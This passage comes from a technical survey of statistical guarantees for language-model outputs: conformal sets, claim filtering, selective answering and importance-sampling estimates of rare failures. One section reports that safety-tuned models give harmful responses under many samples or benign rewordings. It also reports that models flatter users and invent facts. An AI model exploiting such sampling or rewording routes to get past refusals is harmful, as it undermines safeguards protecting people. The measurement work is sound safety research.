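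Quach and colleagues tested CLM on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, repeating each experiment 100 times. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, measuring confidence by quality scores instead of by the number of samples more than halved the set size, averaged over the range of targets. For the longer texts, counting samples gave sets of about the same size, but it drew more unnecessary samples than the version that used the best quality score.

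### Setting the number of samples in advance

CLM has to inspect each output to determine whether to draw another. Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), by Shahrokhi and colleagues, sets the number of samples from the prompt alone, so a system can generate them all at once.

GPS first trains a predictor, on separate data, to estimate the chance f(x) that one output for prompt x is admissible. If the estimate were exact, the number of samples needed for an error rate α would be

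q(x) = ⌈ ln α / ln(1 − f(x)) ⌉.

For α = 0.1, q(x) is 4 when f(x) = 0.5 and 22 when f(x) = 0.1. Because the estimate is not exact, GPS computes how far K exceeded q(x) on each calibration prompt, counting the excess as zero if K was smaller. It applies the rank rule to these excesses and adds the resulting threshold to q(x) for every new prompt. With a threshold of 2, the two example prompts would get 6 and 24 samples. GPS abstains if the total is above the sampling limit, which was 25 in the experiments.

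The guarantee is the ordinary conformal one, and an abstention counts as a success because it formally means returning the set of all possible outputs, which includes an admissible one. If the system abstains on a share a of prompts, the failure rate among the prompts it answers is therefore bounded only by α/(1 − a).

The main experiment compares GPS with CLM on code, mathematics and trivia. Shahrokhi and colleagues tightened α so that GPS would give the same PAC guarantee as CLM, with δ = 0.05. The table shows the results for the language model GPT-4o mini on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with 1,250 problems used for calibration. The fourth column is the third minus the second.

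| Target error rate | GPS abstains | GPS covers, counting abstentions | GPS returns a set with a right answer | CLM abstains (best variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

CLM either finds a valid combination of thresholds or abstains on every problem, so an abstention rate of 0.90 means that calibration failed in 90 of the 100 runs. GPS can abstain on individual problems. Tightening its target from 0.20 to 0.10 raised the share of sets with a right answer from 0.82 to 0.90 among the problems it answered, but lowered the share of all problems for which the user received a right answer from 0.76 to 0.64.

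The advantage over CLM depends on the predictor. The predictor in the table used the internal activations of Phi-2, a smaller model, as it processed the prompt. A simpler version, which used only the probability that a language model assigned to the prompt, abstained on every problem at targets of 0.10 and 0.15 and on 97 percent of them at 0.20.

### Reducing the number of human checks

Calibration takes a lot of work when people have to judge the outputs. With 20 outputs for each of 600 prompts, CLM needs 12,000 verdicts, or 1,000 hours of work at five minutes each. In *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) designed SCOPE-Gen to reduce the number of verdicts needed.

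SCOPE-Gen builds its set in three stages. It first generates a batch of outputs, then removes near-duplicates, then removes outputs of low quality. The final set contains an admissible output only if the batch had one and neither filter removed every admissible output. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(batch has one) × P(first filter keeps one, given that the batch had one) × P(second filter keeps one, given that the first did).

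Each factor depends on only one threshold, so the rank argument can control each separately. If an overall α of 0.3 is divided equally among the three stages, each stage must succeed with probability 0.7^(1/3), or about 0.89. Each stage also needs its own share of the calibration data, since reusing examples would make the thresholds depend on each other.

Checking outputs in order reduces the number of checks, because the threshold at each stage depends only on when the first admissible output appears, and a reviewer can stop there. Kladny and colleagues calibrated both methods on 600 examples at α = 0.3 and repeated this 300 times. Besides the three tasks from CLM, they used a model that adds a missing atom to a drug-like molecule. Each cell gives the number of checks per calibration example, the average size of the final set, and the share of runs in which calibration failed.

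| Task | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 6.6 / 2.0 / 0 | 2.9 / 1.2 / 0 |
| Chest X-ray reports | 20.0 / 14.4 / 0.24 | 4.2 / 7.4 / 0.20 |
| News summaries | 20.0 / 6.7 / 0.02 | 3.5 / 3.7 / 0.06 |
| Molecules | 19.3 / 17.4 / 0.10 | 8.6 / 9.4 / 0.10 |

For the X-ray reports, the number of verdicts falls from 12,000 to about 2,500. Limiting CLM to ten outputs per example was not an adequate substitute, because calibration then failed in 82 percent of runs on X-ray reports and in every run on molecules.

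The difference in set size is harder to interpret because the two methods give different guarantees. SCOPE-Gen bounds the failure rate on average over calibration sets, while CLM gives a PAC guarantee, which bounds it with high probability over calibration sets. Kladny and colleagues convert CLM's guarantee into an average one using the fact that coverage of 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ implies average coverage of at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ). At δ = 0.05, CLM must therefore target a failure rate of 0.26 to match SCOPE-Gen at α = 0.3. This conversion allows for the possibility that a bad calibration set could give no coverage, so some of the extra outputs in CLM's sets are there to meet a stricter guarantee.

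All the checks in these experiments were automatic, but SCOPE-Gen's calibration also failed less often than CLM's when radiologists graded the reports.

### When more caution can backfire

The proof of conformal risk control requires that a more cautious setting never make the result worse on any example. This holds when being more cautious means adding outputs to a set that needs only one admissible member, but it may not hold for a system that returns a single output.

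In the experiment on image generators that reproduce their training data, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues start with a prompt that makes the model copy a known image. A language model rewrites the prompt repeatedly, changing one more token each time, and the image generator draws a picture for each version. The system returns the first picture whose score meets a threshold meant to rule out copies. A stricter threshold usually leads to a more heavily rewritten prompt and a more original picture, but for a particular prompt the fifth version might produce a closer copy than the fourth.

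Conf-Gen, their framework, allows for such exceptions. A developer supplies two functions. The selection function C_λ takes the prompt and the sequence of generated outputs and returns what the user will see, which may be a set, a sequence or a single output. The admissibility function A grades the result as 0 or 1, or on a scale. Calibration chooses the smallest λ at which the average grade over n examples reaches γ(n + 1)/n, where γ is the target. For γ = 0.9 and n = 99, the grades must add up to at least 90. The expected grade of a new result is then at least γ.

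Conf-Gen replaces the requirement on every example with a weaker one, that the expected grade of a new example never falls as λ rises. More precisely, this must hold conditional on the two values of λ that the calibration rule would choose with and without the new example. Grades may fall on some prompts as long as gains on others offset them.

This extends the theory to useful cases, but the developer can no longer be sure from the system's design alone that the condition holds, because it depends on how prompts and outputs are distributed. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is harder to verify formally when the system returns one output. They consider it reasonable for the images because exceptions should be rare. The guarantee therefore holds only for data that meet the condition, whereas the ordinary conformal guarantee holds for any exchangeable data.

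The calibration data are exchangeable examples, each with its generated outputs and their grades. If the grade of a set depends only on the grades of its members, people can grade every output once, and the developer can then try any number of selection functions without more grading. SCOPE-Gen's shortcut doesn't allow this because it leaves the outputs after the first admissible one ungraded.

Conf-Gen can also replace several thresholds with one. On trivia questions, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used the same language model and quality score as CLM, stopped sampling as soon as one answer scored above λ, and then removed exact duplicates. Both methods met their targets, and Conf-Gen returned shorter lists at most target levels. This suggests that, at least for short answers, CLM's separate filters for quality and similarity lengthen the lists more than they shorten them.

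### When none of the samples is admissible

If every sample is bad, no rule for selecting among them can succeed. This happened in about 23 percent of the chest X-ray cases. GPT-4o mini solves about 85 percent of the MATH problems at least once in 25 attempts, so a method that always answers cannot reduce its failure rate below about 15 percent.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, suggest calculating this limit before calibrating. The developer draws a fixed number of outputs for each of n calibration prompts and counts the prompts, F, on which all of them are inadmissible. They give the minimum achievable risk as

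F / (n + 1),

and then use conformal risk control to decide which of the sampled answers to return, keeping those with a high enough reliability score. The score is higher for answers that agree with the other samples.

Their formula gives a minimum α that is slightly too low for their own method. The calibration rule adds 1 for the new prompt, so it requires α to be at least (F + 1)/(n + 1). If 14 of 99 prompts have no admissible output, the formula gives a minimum of 0.14, but no threshold satisfies the rule until α reaches 0.15. The count is also only an estimate of the true limit. In this example, a 95 percent interval for the share of such prompts runs from about 0.08 to 0.23.

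The rank argument leads to the same requirement. A calibration prompt with no admissible output has an infinite K, and with n = 99 and α = 0.1, ten such prompts are enough to make the 90th smallest value infinite. (Shahrokhi and colleagues put the number at more than ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, which would be more than 90, but this appears to be a slip.)

Drawing more samples lowers the limit, but only as far as the generator allows. Suppose that it is right half the time on 70 percent of prompts, 5 percent of the time on another 20 percent, and never on the remaining 10 percent:

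| Samples per prompt | Share of prompts with no admissible output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

Drawing 100 samples instead of 20 takes five times as much computation and cannot bring the limit below 0.10. When a target is infeasible, methods usually report that calibration has failed, as CLM and SCOPE-Gen do. Abstaining on selected prompts, as GPS does, is more useful, provided that the predictor can identify in advance the prompts for which sampling will not produce an admissible output.

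### Finding the admissible output

The guarantee is that the set contains an admissible output, but the user still has to find it. In Kladny and colleagues' experiment, SCOPE-Gen returned seven X-ray reports on average. Suppose that every set had exactly seven, and that 70 percent of the sets contained one admissible report and the rest contained none. The guarantee at α = 0.3 would hold, yet a doctor who picked a report at random would get an admissible one only 10 percent of the time.

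Returning a set of outputs does not change r(x), the probability that a single output fails, so the generator is no more reliable. Li and colleagues report that sets do much better than the model's single most likely answer on six question-answering datasets. But they count a set as correct if any of its members is right, which gives sets an advantage over single answers even if a user could not pick out the right member.

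A programmer with a complete test suite can keep sampling until a program passes, so calibration is mainly useful for predicting how many attempts that will take. A user who cannot tell good outputs from bad gains little from the guarantee. Conformal sets are most useful between these extremes, when a person can recognise a good answer but needs time to read each candidate. A doctor looking at an X-ray is in this position, and the size of the set indicates how much reading the doctor has left.

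Sets also suit answers better than actions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues apply Conf-Gen to an AI agent that carries out tasks on websites, such as reserving a hotel. Each output is a complete attempt at the task, and the guarantee is that at least one attempt succeeds, as judged by a language model. But a user who wanted one room could end up with two if two of the attempts made a booking.

Quach and colleagues help with the search by highlighting individual sentences in the set. A separate threshold, again with a PAC guarantee, limits the probability that any highlighted sentence is wrong. By the union bound, this guarantee and the one for the set both hold with confidence at least 1 − 2δ. A doctor could then rely on a highlighted sentence such as "The heart is mildly enlarged" even if the report around it contained mistakes. The method can meet this second guarantee by highlighting very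 little, so its usefulness depends on how many correct sentences it highlights.

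## Guarantees for a single answer: removing claims and abstaining

Most chatbot users receive one answer rather than a set to search through. A developer can bound the probability that this answer is inadmissible by deleting the claims most likely to be false, or by withholding the whole answer, before the user sees it. Both approaches compare a confidence score with a threshold set on labelled examples, and both leave the user with less information.

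### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, count an answer as correct if a reference, such as Wikipedia, supports every claim in it. Their method uses a language model to split the answer into claims, scores each claim, deletes those with low scores and merges the rest into a new text. The most useful score in their tests came from generating five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many of them contained the claim.

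Suppose a model makes five claims about Marie Curie, with scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.90 | Yes |
| She studied in Paris | 0.75 | Yes |
| She died in 1936 | 0.55 | No (1934) |
| She had two daughters | 0.40 | Yes |

If the method keeps only claims that score above the threshold, the lowest safe threshold for this answer is 0.55, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. To calibrate, people check the claims in n answers, the developer records the lowest safe threshold for each, and the conformal rank rule picks one of these n numbers. With n = 25 and α = 0.2, it is the 21st smallest. If that is 0.60, the Curie answer loses the wrong date and also the true claim about her daughters. The guarantee for a new answer is

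P( the reference supports every remaining claim ) ≥ 1 − α.

This standard is hard for a long answer to meet because a single false claim violates it, but an answer with no claims left still passes. The Beta formula from the previous section implies that, with only 25 calibration examples, true coverage is below 0.80 for about 42 percent of calibration sets and below 0.70 for 9 percent.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MATH. They labelled every claim themselves and randomly split each set of 50 answers 1,000 times, using 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. On average, the share of correct answers closely matched the target.

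The table gives approximate results for the count-based score. For comparison, the last column shows the calculated share of answers a developer would have to blank out at random, leaving the others untouched, to reach the same level of correctness.

| Dataset | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed | Answers to blank at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | 50% | 73% |
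| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | 25% | 60% |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | 10% | 60% |

The scores therefore do much better than abstaining at random on mathematics, but the advantage is smaller on biographies, where most answers lost about half their claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee that allows a fixed share of the remaining claims to be wrong, but it kept few extra claims.

### Claims that depend on one another

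The method assumes that the merged text is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct. This requires that people can judge each claim on its own and that deleting one claim doesn't change what the others mean. Errors don't need to be statistically independent. The guarantee holds even if false claims cluster in a few answers, because calibration treats each answer as a single example.

Deleting a claim can leave a text that is true but misleading, like the earlier leaflet summary without its warning about alcohol. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a version that avoids the assumption by having reviewers check the merged text at each step, which takes more work. But a misleading text would still pass if the reference supports it.

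The problem is worse in step-by-step reasoning. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a straight line. The model derives two expressions for the slope, then sets them equal and solves for an unknown. Filtering the claims separately deleted the second expression but kept the step that relies on it.

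They instead require each step to be deducible from the prompt, accepted background facts and earlier steps. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The method removes claims whose estimated risk is above a threshold, then any claim that depends on a removed one. Calibration works as before, except that an answer's safe threshold is now the point at which the remaining steps first fail this requirement.

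On MATH, about 90 percent of the filtered answers met this stricter standard when the method kept close to 80 percent of the claims, and about 85 percent did when it kept nearly 90 percent. Mohri and Hashimoto's method missed its targets under the stricter definition. Filtering claims separately and then deleting those left without support produced coherent answers, but it often exceeded the target by removing more claims than necessary.

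*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the approach assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable. This is only partly right, because if people judge the filtered answers directly, the lower bound on correctness requires only exchangeable examples and holds even when the graphs are poor. To save work, however, Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated on labels that relied on the graphs. The results still held when checked against direct human judgments on MATH, but they found some miscalibration on FELM, a set of word problems for which they had no direct judgments. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long answers, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical.

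### Two error rates for a system that can refuse

Deleting claims makes little sense when the answer is a single fact. The alternative is selective answering: the system answers if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". There are then two failure rates to bound. The joint rate is the probability that the system answers and is wrong, and the conditional rate is the probability that it is wrong given that it answers:

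P(answers and is wrong) = P(answers) × P(wrong | answers).

Suppose a system answers 10 percent of prompts and gets half of those answers wrong. Its joint error rate, measured over all prompts, is 5 percent, and its conditional error rate, measured over answered prompts, is 50 percent. A company that pays compensation for each wrong answer can budget from the joint rate, but a patient who has just received an answer needs to know the conditional rate.

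A bound on the joint rate is also much easier to meet by abstaining than a bound on the conditional rate. Suppose a system would be wrong on 30 percent of prompts if it answered them all. Refusing five prompts in six at random would lower its joint rate to 5 percent. Its conditional rate would stay at 30 percent, because random refusals remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. Lowering the conditional rate requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

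### Bounding the joint rate

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) controls the probability that the model answers and is wrong. Raising the threshold for answering can only turn answers into refusals, so the number of wrong answers never rises and conformal risk control applies directly. With 999 calibration prompts and α = 0.05, the method picks the lowest threshold that gives at most 49 wrong answers on those prompts.

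Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues score confidence by how well the model's answers agree. Gemini Pro gives a main answer and ten more at a higher temperature, then judges how many of the ten match the main one. On Temporal Sequences, a dataset with many long answers, this score led to fewer refusals than one based on the probability of the text. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't detect errors the model makes consistently.

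They also needed an automatic way to decide which answers were wrong, so they tested possible checkers on 100 hand-labelled answers from Temporal Sequences. A word-overlap score (F1) misjudged 45 of them, and a simpler score that counts how many of the reference's words appear in the answer misjudged 13. They chose a language model as the checker and set its cut-off so that it made four errors. They calculated that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by up to five percentage points on average, which is as large as many target error rates.

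### Bounding the conditional rate

A stricter threshold can raise the conditional error rate. If a system gives ten answers and one is wrong, the rate is 10 percent. If a stricter threshold removes one of the right answers, the rate rises to about 11 percent. Standard conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that this difficulty defeats a published method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC). LEC uses the most permissive threshold for which

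(wrong answers + 1) ≤ α × (answers given)

on the calibration data. Searching through many thresholds favours those that look good by luck. For one artificial distribution, with 25 calibration prompts and a target of 20 percent, they calculate an exact error rate of 20.8 percent. The excess is small, but it comes from dividing about 0.002 by an answer rate of about 26 percent. If the system answered only 1 percent of prompts, the same 0.002 would raise the error rate to about 41 percent.

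A safer method is to put a confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. Suppose that at some threshold a system answers 80 of 200 calibration prompts and gets 4 wrong. The 95 percent Clopper–Pearson bound on the joint rate, the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer, is 0.045. The bound on the conditional rate, the share of answers that are wrong, is 0.11. If a stricter threshold left 40 answers with 2 wrong, the observed conditional rate would still be 5 percent, but its bound would rise to 0.15 because there would be fewer answers to estimate it from. The developer must also correct for trying several thresholds, as when choosing the best of several systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies this kind of bound to any uncertainty score and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target.

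*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) likewise gives a PAC guarantee for the conditional rate. To reduce the need for human labels, the method uses an automatic classifier to label about 10,000 further answers and includes a bound on the classifier's labelling errors in the guarantee. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports the lowest bound it can achieve.

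Lee and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with a target error rate of 0.25 and δ = 0.02. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73 percent of the questions with a reported error rate of 0.159, and Alpaca-7B answered 32 percent with a reported rate of 0.069. They define these as conditional rates (errors among answered questions), but the numbers look more like joint rates (errors among all questions). The method is designed to refuse as little as possible, so it would be odd for Alpaca to refuse two thirds of the questions when its error rate was so far below the target. Dividing each reported rate by the answer rate gives about 0.22 for both models, just under the target. The results meet the target either way, but if the rates are joint, the share of Alpaca's answers that are wrong is about three times the reported rate.

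Xu and colleagues argue for the conditional rate on the ground that anyone can observe whether a system has answered. Their method fixes the answer rate first, by applying the rank rule to uncertainty scores, and then bounds correctness with Bayes's rule:

P(correct | answers) = P(answers | correct) × P(correct) / P(answers).

Suppose a model gets 60 of 99 calibration prompts right and the developer wants it to answer half of all prompts. Of its 50 least uncertain answers, 42 are right. The method takes P(answers | correct) to be at least 42/61, or 0.69, and P(answers) to be at most 0.51. Using 60/99 for P(correct) gives a lower bound of 0.82 on P(correct | answers).

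But 60/99 is only the accuracy in the sample, and the 95 percent lower bound on the true accuracy is about 0.52. Replacing 60/99 with 0.52 and changing nothing else lowers the result to 0.70. Xu and colleagues call theirs a finite-sample guarantee, but using the sample accuracy in place of the true accuracy makes it closer to an estimate. In their experiments with small language models on six datasets, the best average accuracy among the answers given was 75 percent. Their uncertainty score, which uses the model's internal activations, generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives.

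### The price in refusals

A system can't meet a bound on the conditional rate by refusing at random, but it can by answering only a few easy questions. Any report of the bound therefore has to include the answer rate. Wang and colleagues report both, and they count a failed calibration as a refusal of every prompt.

Their replacement for LEC starts from a threshold certified as safe on separate labelled data. It may then use the calibration data to loosen the threshold, but it limits the number of steps so that the safety margin would cover the loss even if every newly accepted answer were wrong. The table compares SC-D, the less cautious of their two versions, with LEC at a target error rate of 20 percent. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered and the percentage of those answers that were wrong.

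| Model | CommonsenseQA, LEC | CommonsenseQA, SC-D | TriviaQA, LEC | TriviaQA, SC-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8 / 19.4 | 67.2 / 8.0 | 34.7 / 19.9 | 0.4 / 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 / 16.0 | 77.5 / 7.8 | 63.8 / 20.2 | 39.0 / 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.7 / 20.0 | 60.7 / 8.8 | 37.0 / 20.2 | 5.8 / 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9 / 18.9 | 70.6 / 8.5 | 39.2 / 19.9 | 23.3 / 9.1 |

On TriviaQA, requiring the proof removed nearly all of the smallest model's answers, and the more cautious version removed every answer from all four models. Part of this loss comes from design choices. For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, starting from the most permissive certified threshold instead of the one with the widest margin raised the answer rate to almost 100 percent, with 16 percent of answers wrong.

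Learn Then Test, the procedure behind CLM, answered more questions than SC-D in 51 of 60 comparisons. It also gives a PAC guarantee, while SC-D's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. On this evidence, a developer has little reason to prefer SC-D.

Systems that can abstain should be compared at the same answer rate. If system A answers 90 percent of questions with 10 percent wrong, and system B answers 50 percent with 6 percent wrong, B may only be skipping the questions that A gets wrong. For a fair comparison, A should also answer only the half it is most confident about. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this argument against studies that train models to abstain, which typically report a single score even though each trained model has its own fixed answer rate. Xu and colleagues compare methods at the same answer rates, from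 10 to 90 percent.

### The price in vagueness

The loss from filtering an answer is usually measured by the share of claims removed, which treats all claims as equally important. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also checked whether the answer to the problem remained after filtering. At α = 0.1, only 64 percent of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with Mohri and Hashimoto's method. The rest contained no errors but left the user to finish the problem.

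Removing claims can also hide the fact that a question is ambiguous. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people of that name and wrote that it needed more information to tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, the blues guitarist. This answer counts as a success under the guarantee, even if the user meant the American football player.

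Whether a guarantee allows vague answers depends on the direction of its test for correctness. Mohri and Hashimoto require the reference to imply the answer, so "Marie Curie was a scientist" passes as an answer to any question about her. They also count subjective claims as supported. Lee and colleagues require the answer to imply the reference, which in principle rules out vague answers. In practice, their labels were more lenient. For a reference that dates a film to 25 December 2008, they accepted an answer that gave only the year and got the film's title wrong. Their rule also accepts an answer that gives the right date but names the wrong director, because the date alone implies the reference. Requiring implication in both directions would exclude both vague answers and answers with added errors, but it would also reject an answer for adding a true detail that the reference leaves out.

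## Failures too rare to observe by ordinary sampling

A threshold set on 1,000 labelled answers cannot control a failure that occurs once in a million outputs, because the 1,000 answers are unlikely to include one. Counting failures in fresh samples takes about three million clean outputs to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Researchers have looked for methods that need fewer samples. Some sample from a different model that fails more often and correct for the difference. Others work towards the rare failures through milder, more common ones, or extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to failing. These methods all give estimates, but a tester who can see the model's token probabilities can also compute certified bounds by adding up the probabilities of possible outputs. In practice these are mostly lower bounds on the failure probability, which can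 prove that a generator is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### Reweighting outputs from another model

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, the proposal, which fails more often than the generator. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the proposal gives to output y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is inadmissible and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

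r(x) = Σ p(y|x) h(y) = Σ q(y|x) · [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] · h(y), summed over all outputs y.

The right-hand side is the average of w(y)h(y) over outputs from the proposal, where the weight w(y) is p(y|x)/q(y|x). The tester therefore draws k outputs Y₁, …, Y_k from the proposal and computes

r̂ = (1/k) Σ w(Y_i) h(Y_i).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals r(x) on average, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the generator can.

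Suppose the generator fails with probability 0.0001, and the proposal produces each of the same failures 2,000 times as often, so it fails with probability 0.2. Each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The tester finds about 100 failures in 500 samples from the proposal, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9 percent of that value. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million outputs for the same precision.

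The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the generator. Every weight would then equal r(x), so a single sample would give r(x) exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing r(x), but it shows that a good proposal must roughly match the generator's proportions as well as fail often. If the proposal mostly fails in ways that the generator rarely does, most of the weights are close to zero and a few are very large.

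### Harmful outputs from models that usually refuse

Angell and colleagues first measured how much ordinary testing misses. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models into answering. For each request, they generated one output by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and 10,000 by random sampling at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one harmful output.

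| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples per request, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each.

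A separate judge model graded each output from 0 to 1, and grades of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. With 10,000 outputs per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one output on 63 percent of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The judge was probably more accurate than this on Olmo-3's outputs, since a false-alarm rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to explain that model's entire 17.9 percent. The false-alarm rate could be higher for the other models, because they word their refusals differently.

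Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of each model as the proposal for importance sampling. They chose its settings on a tenth of the requests and used that proposal for all of them. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000, and overall they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

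They also estimated how often two of the models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger where the fault was rarer.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the rarest failures. The main comparison excludes every request for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no failure, and a rare-event method is most needed for those requests. One published estimate is 5.0 × 10^−12, and at that rate a tester would need about 200 billion ordinary samples to expect one failure. Even a direct count of 10 failures in 10,000 samples is only a rough benchmark, because the 95 percent interval for the failure probability runs from 0.0005 to 0.0018.

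An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, again without any attempt at trickery. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful output was 9.3 × 10^−7 with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from zero to 0.14.

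### Failures that the proposal misses

An importance-sampling estimate can look precise and still be far too low. Suppose the generator has two kinds of failure, A with probability 0.00001 and B with probability 0.001, so r(x) is 0.00101. The proposal produces A half the time but B only once in a million outputs.

A tester who draws 1,000 outputs from this proposal finds about 500 failures of kind A, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is 0.00001, with a standard error of 3 percent, but the true value is about a hundred times larger. The tester cannot detect the error from the sample, because kind B is absent from 999 in 1,000 such tests. In the remaining test it appears with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate is about 1. The method is unbiased, since the estimates average to the true value of 0.00101 across all tests, but nearly every tester reports a value that is much too low.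 Ordinary sampling of 3,000 outputs would have found a failure of kind B 95 percent of the time.

The same example shows that the estimate does support a lower bound. It is never negative and its average is r(x), so the chance that it reaches 20 times r(x) is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that

r(x) ≥ r̂ / 20.

This holds for any proposal that the tester fixed before drawing the samples. In the example, the lower bound is 0.0000005, which is true but weak. No similar argument gives an upper bound, because the sample may miss a failure with a huge weight. An upper bound requires a limit on how large the weights can be.

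### What it costs to limit the weights

Angell and colleagues keep the weights finite by mixing the generator into the proposal. At each token, the mixed model uses the generator's probabilities with a share α and the altered model's with a share 1 − α. The probability of any token is then at least α times what the generator would give it, so the ratio of the two is at most 1/α. The weight of a whole output is the product of these ratios, and for an output of T tokens the limit is

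w(y) ≤ α^(−T).

With α = 0.5 and T = 100, this limit on the weights is about 10^30, which is much too large to give a useful upper bound.

They also tried sampling only the first few tokens from the altered model and the rest from the generator. The ratios for the later tokens are then all 1, so only the early tokens affect the weight. If the switch comes after 10 tokens and α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2^10, or 1,024.

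A tester could instead mix whole outputs by deciding before each one whether to use the generator, with probability α, or the altered model. The probability of any output y is then at least αp(y|x), so

w(y) ≤ 1/α

however long the output is. This does allow a certificate. If k outputs from the mixture contain no failure, the mixture's failure probability is at most about 3/k at 95 percent confidence, so r(x) is at most 3/(αk). But with α = 0.1, certifying a failure probability of one in a million takes 30 million outputs, about 3 million of which come from the generator itself. Ordinary sampling needs the same 3 million.

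Many draws from the generator are still needed because the altered model may never produce some kinds of failure. Only draws from the generator can reveal these, and bounding their probability at one in a million takes as many such draws as it would without the altered model. Using fewer requires knowledge about the generator's failures that doesn't come from the samples, such as a proof that the altered model produces all of them at least as often as the generator does.

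### Reaching rare failures in stages

Some failures have degrees. A model that sometimes writes 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt will write 2,000 more often and 500 more often still. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are events of increasing severity, and each can happen only if the one before it does, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1)).

Each factor on the right can be large enough to measure even if the product is tiny.

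Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this formula in a method called RareTrap. It needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, it estimated the probability of a reply of at least 6,000 tokens as follows:

1. It sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens.
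2. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those replies, it made small random changes and kept a changed prompt only if the new reply also reached 492 tokens. This produced 900 more results, for a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,022 tokens.
3. It repeated the process from 1,022 tokens, which gave a threshold of 2,243, and then from 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 233 of the 1,000 replies reached 6,000 tokens.

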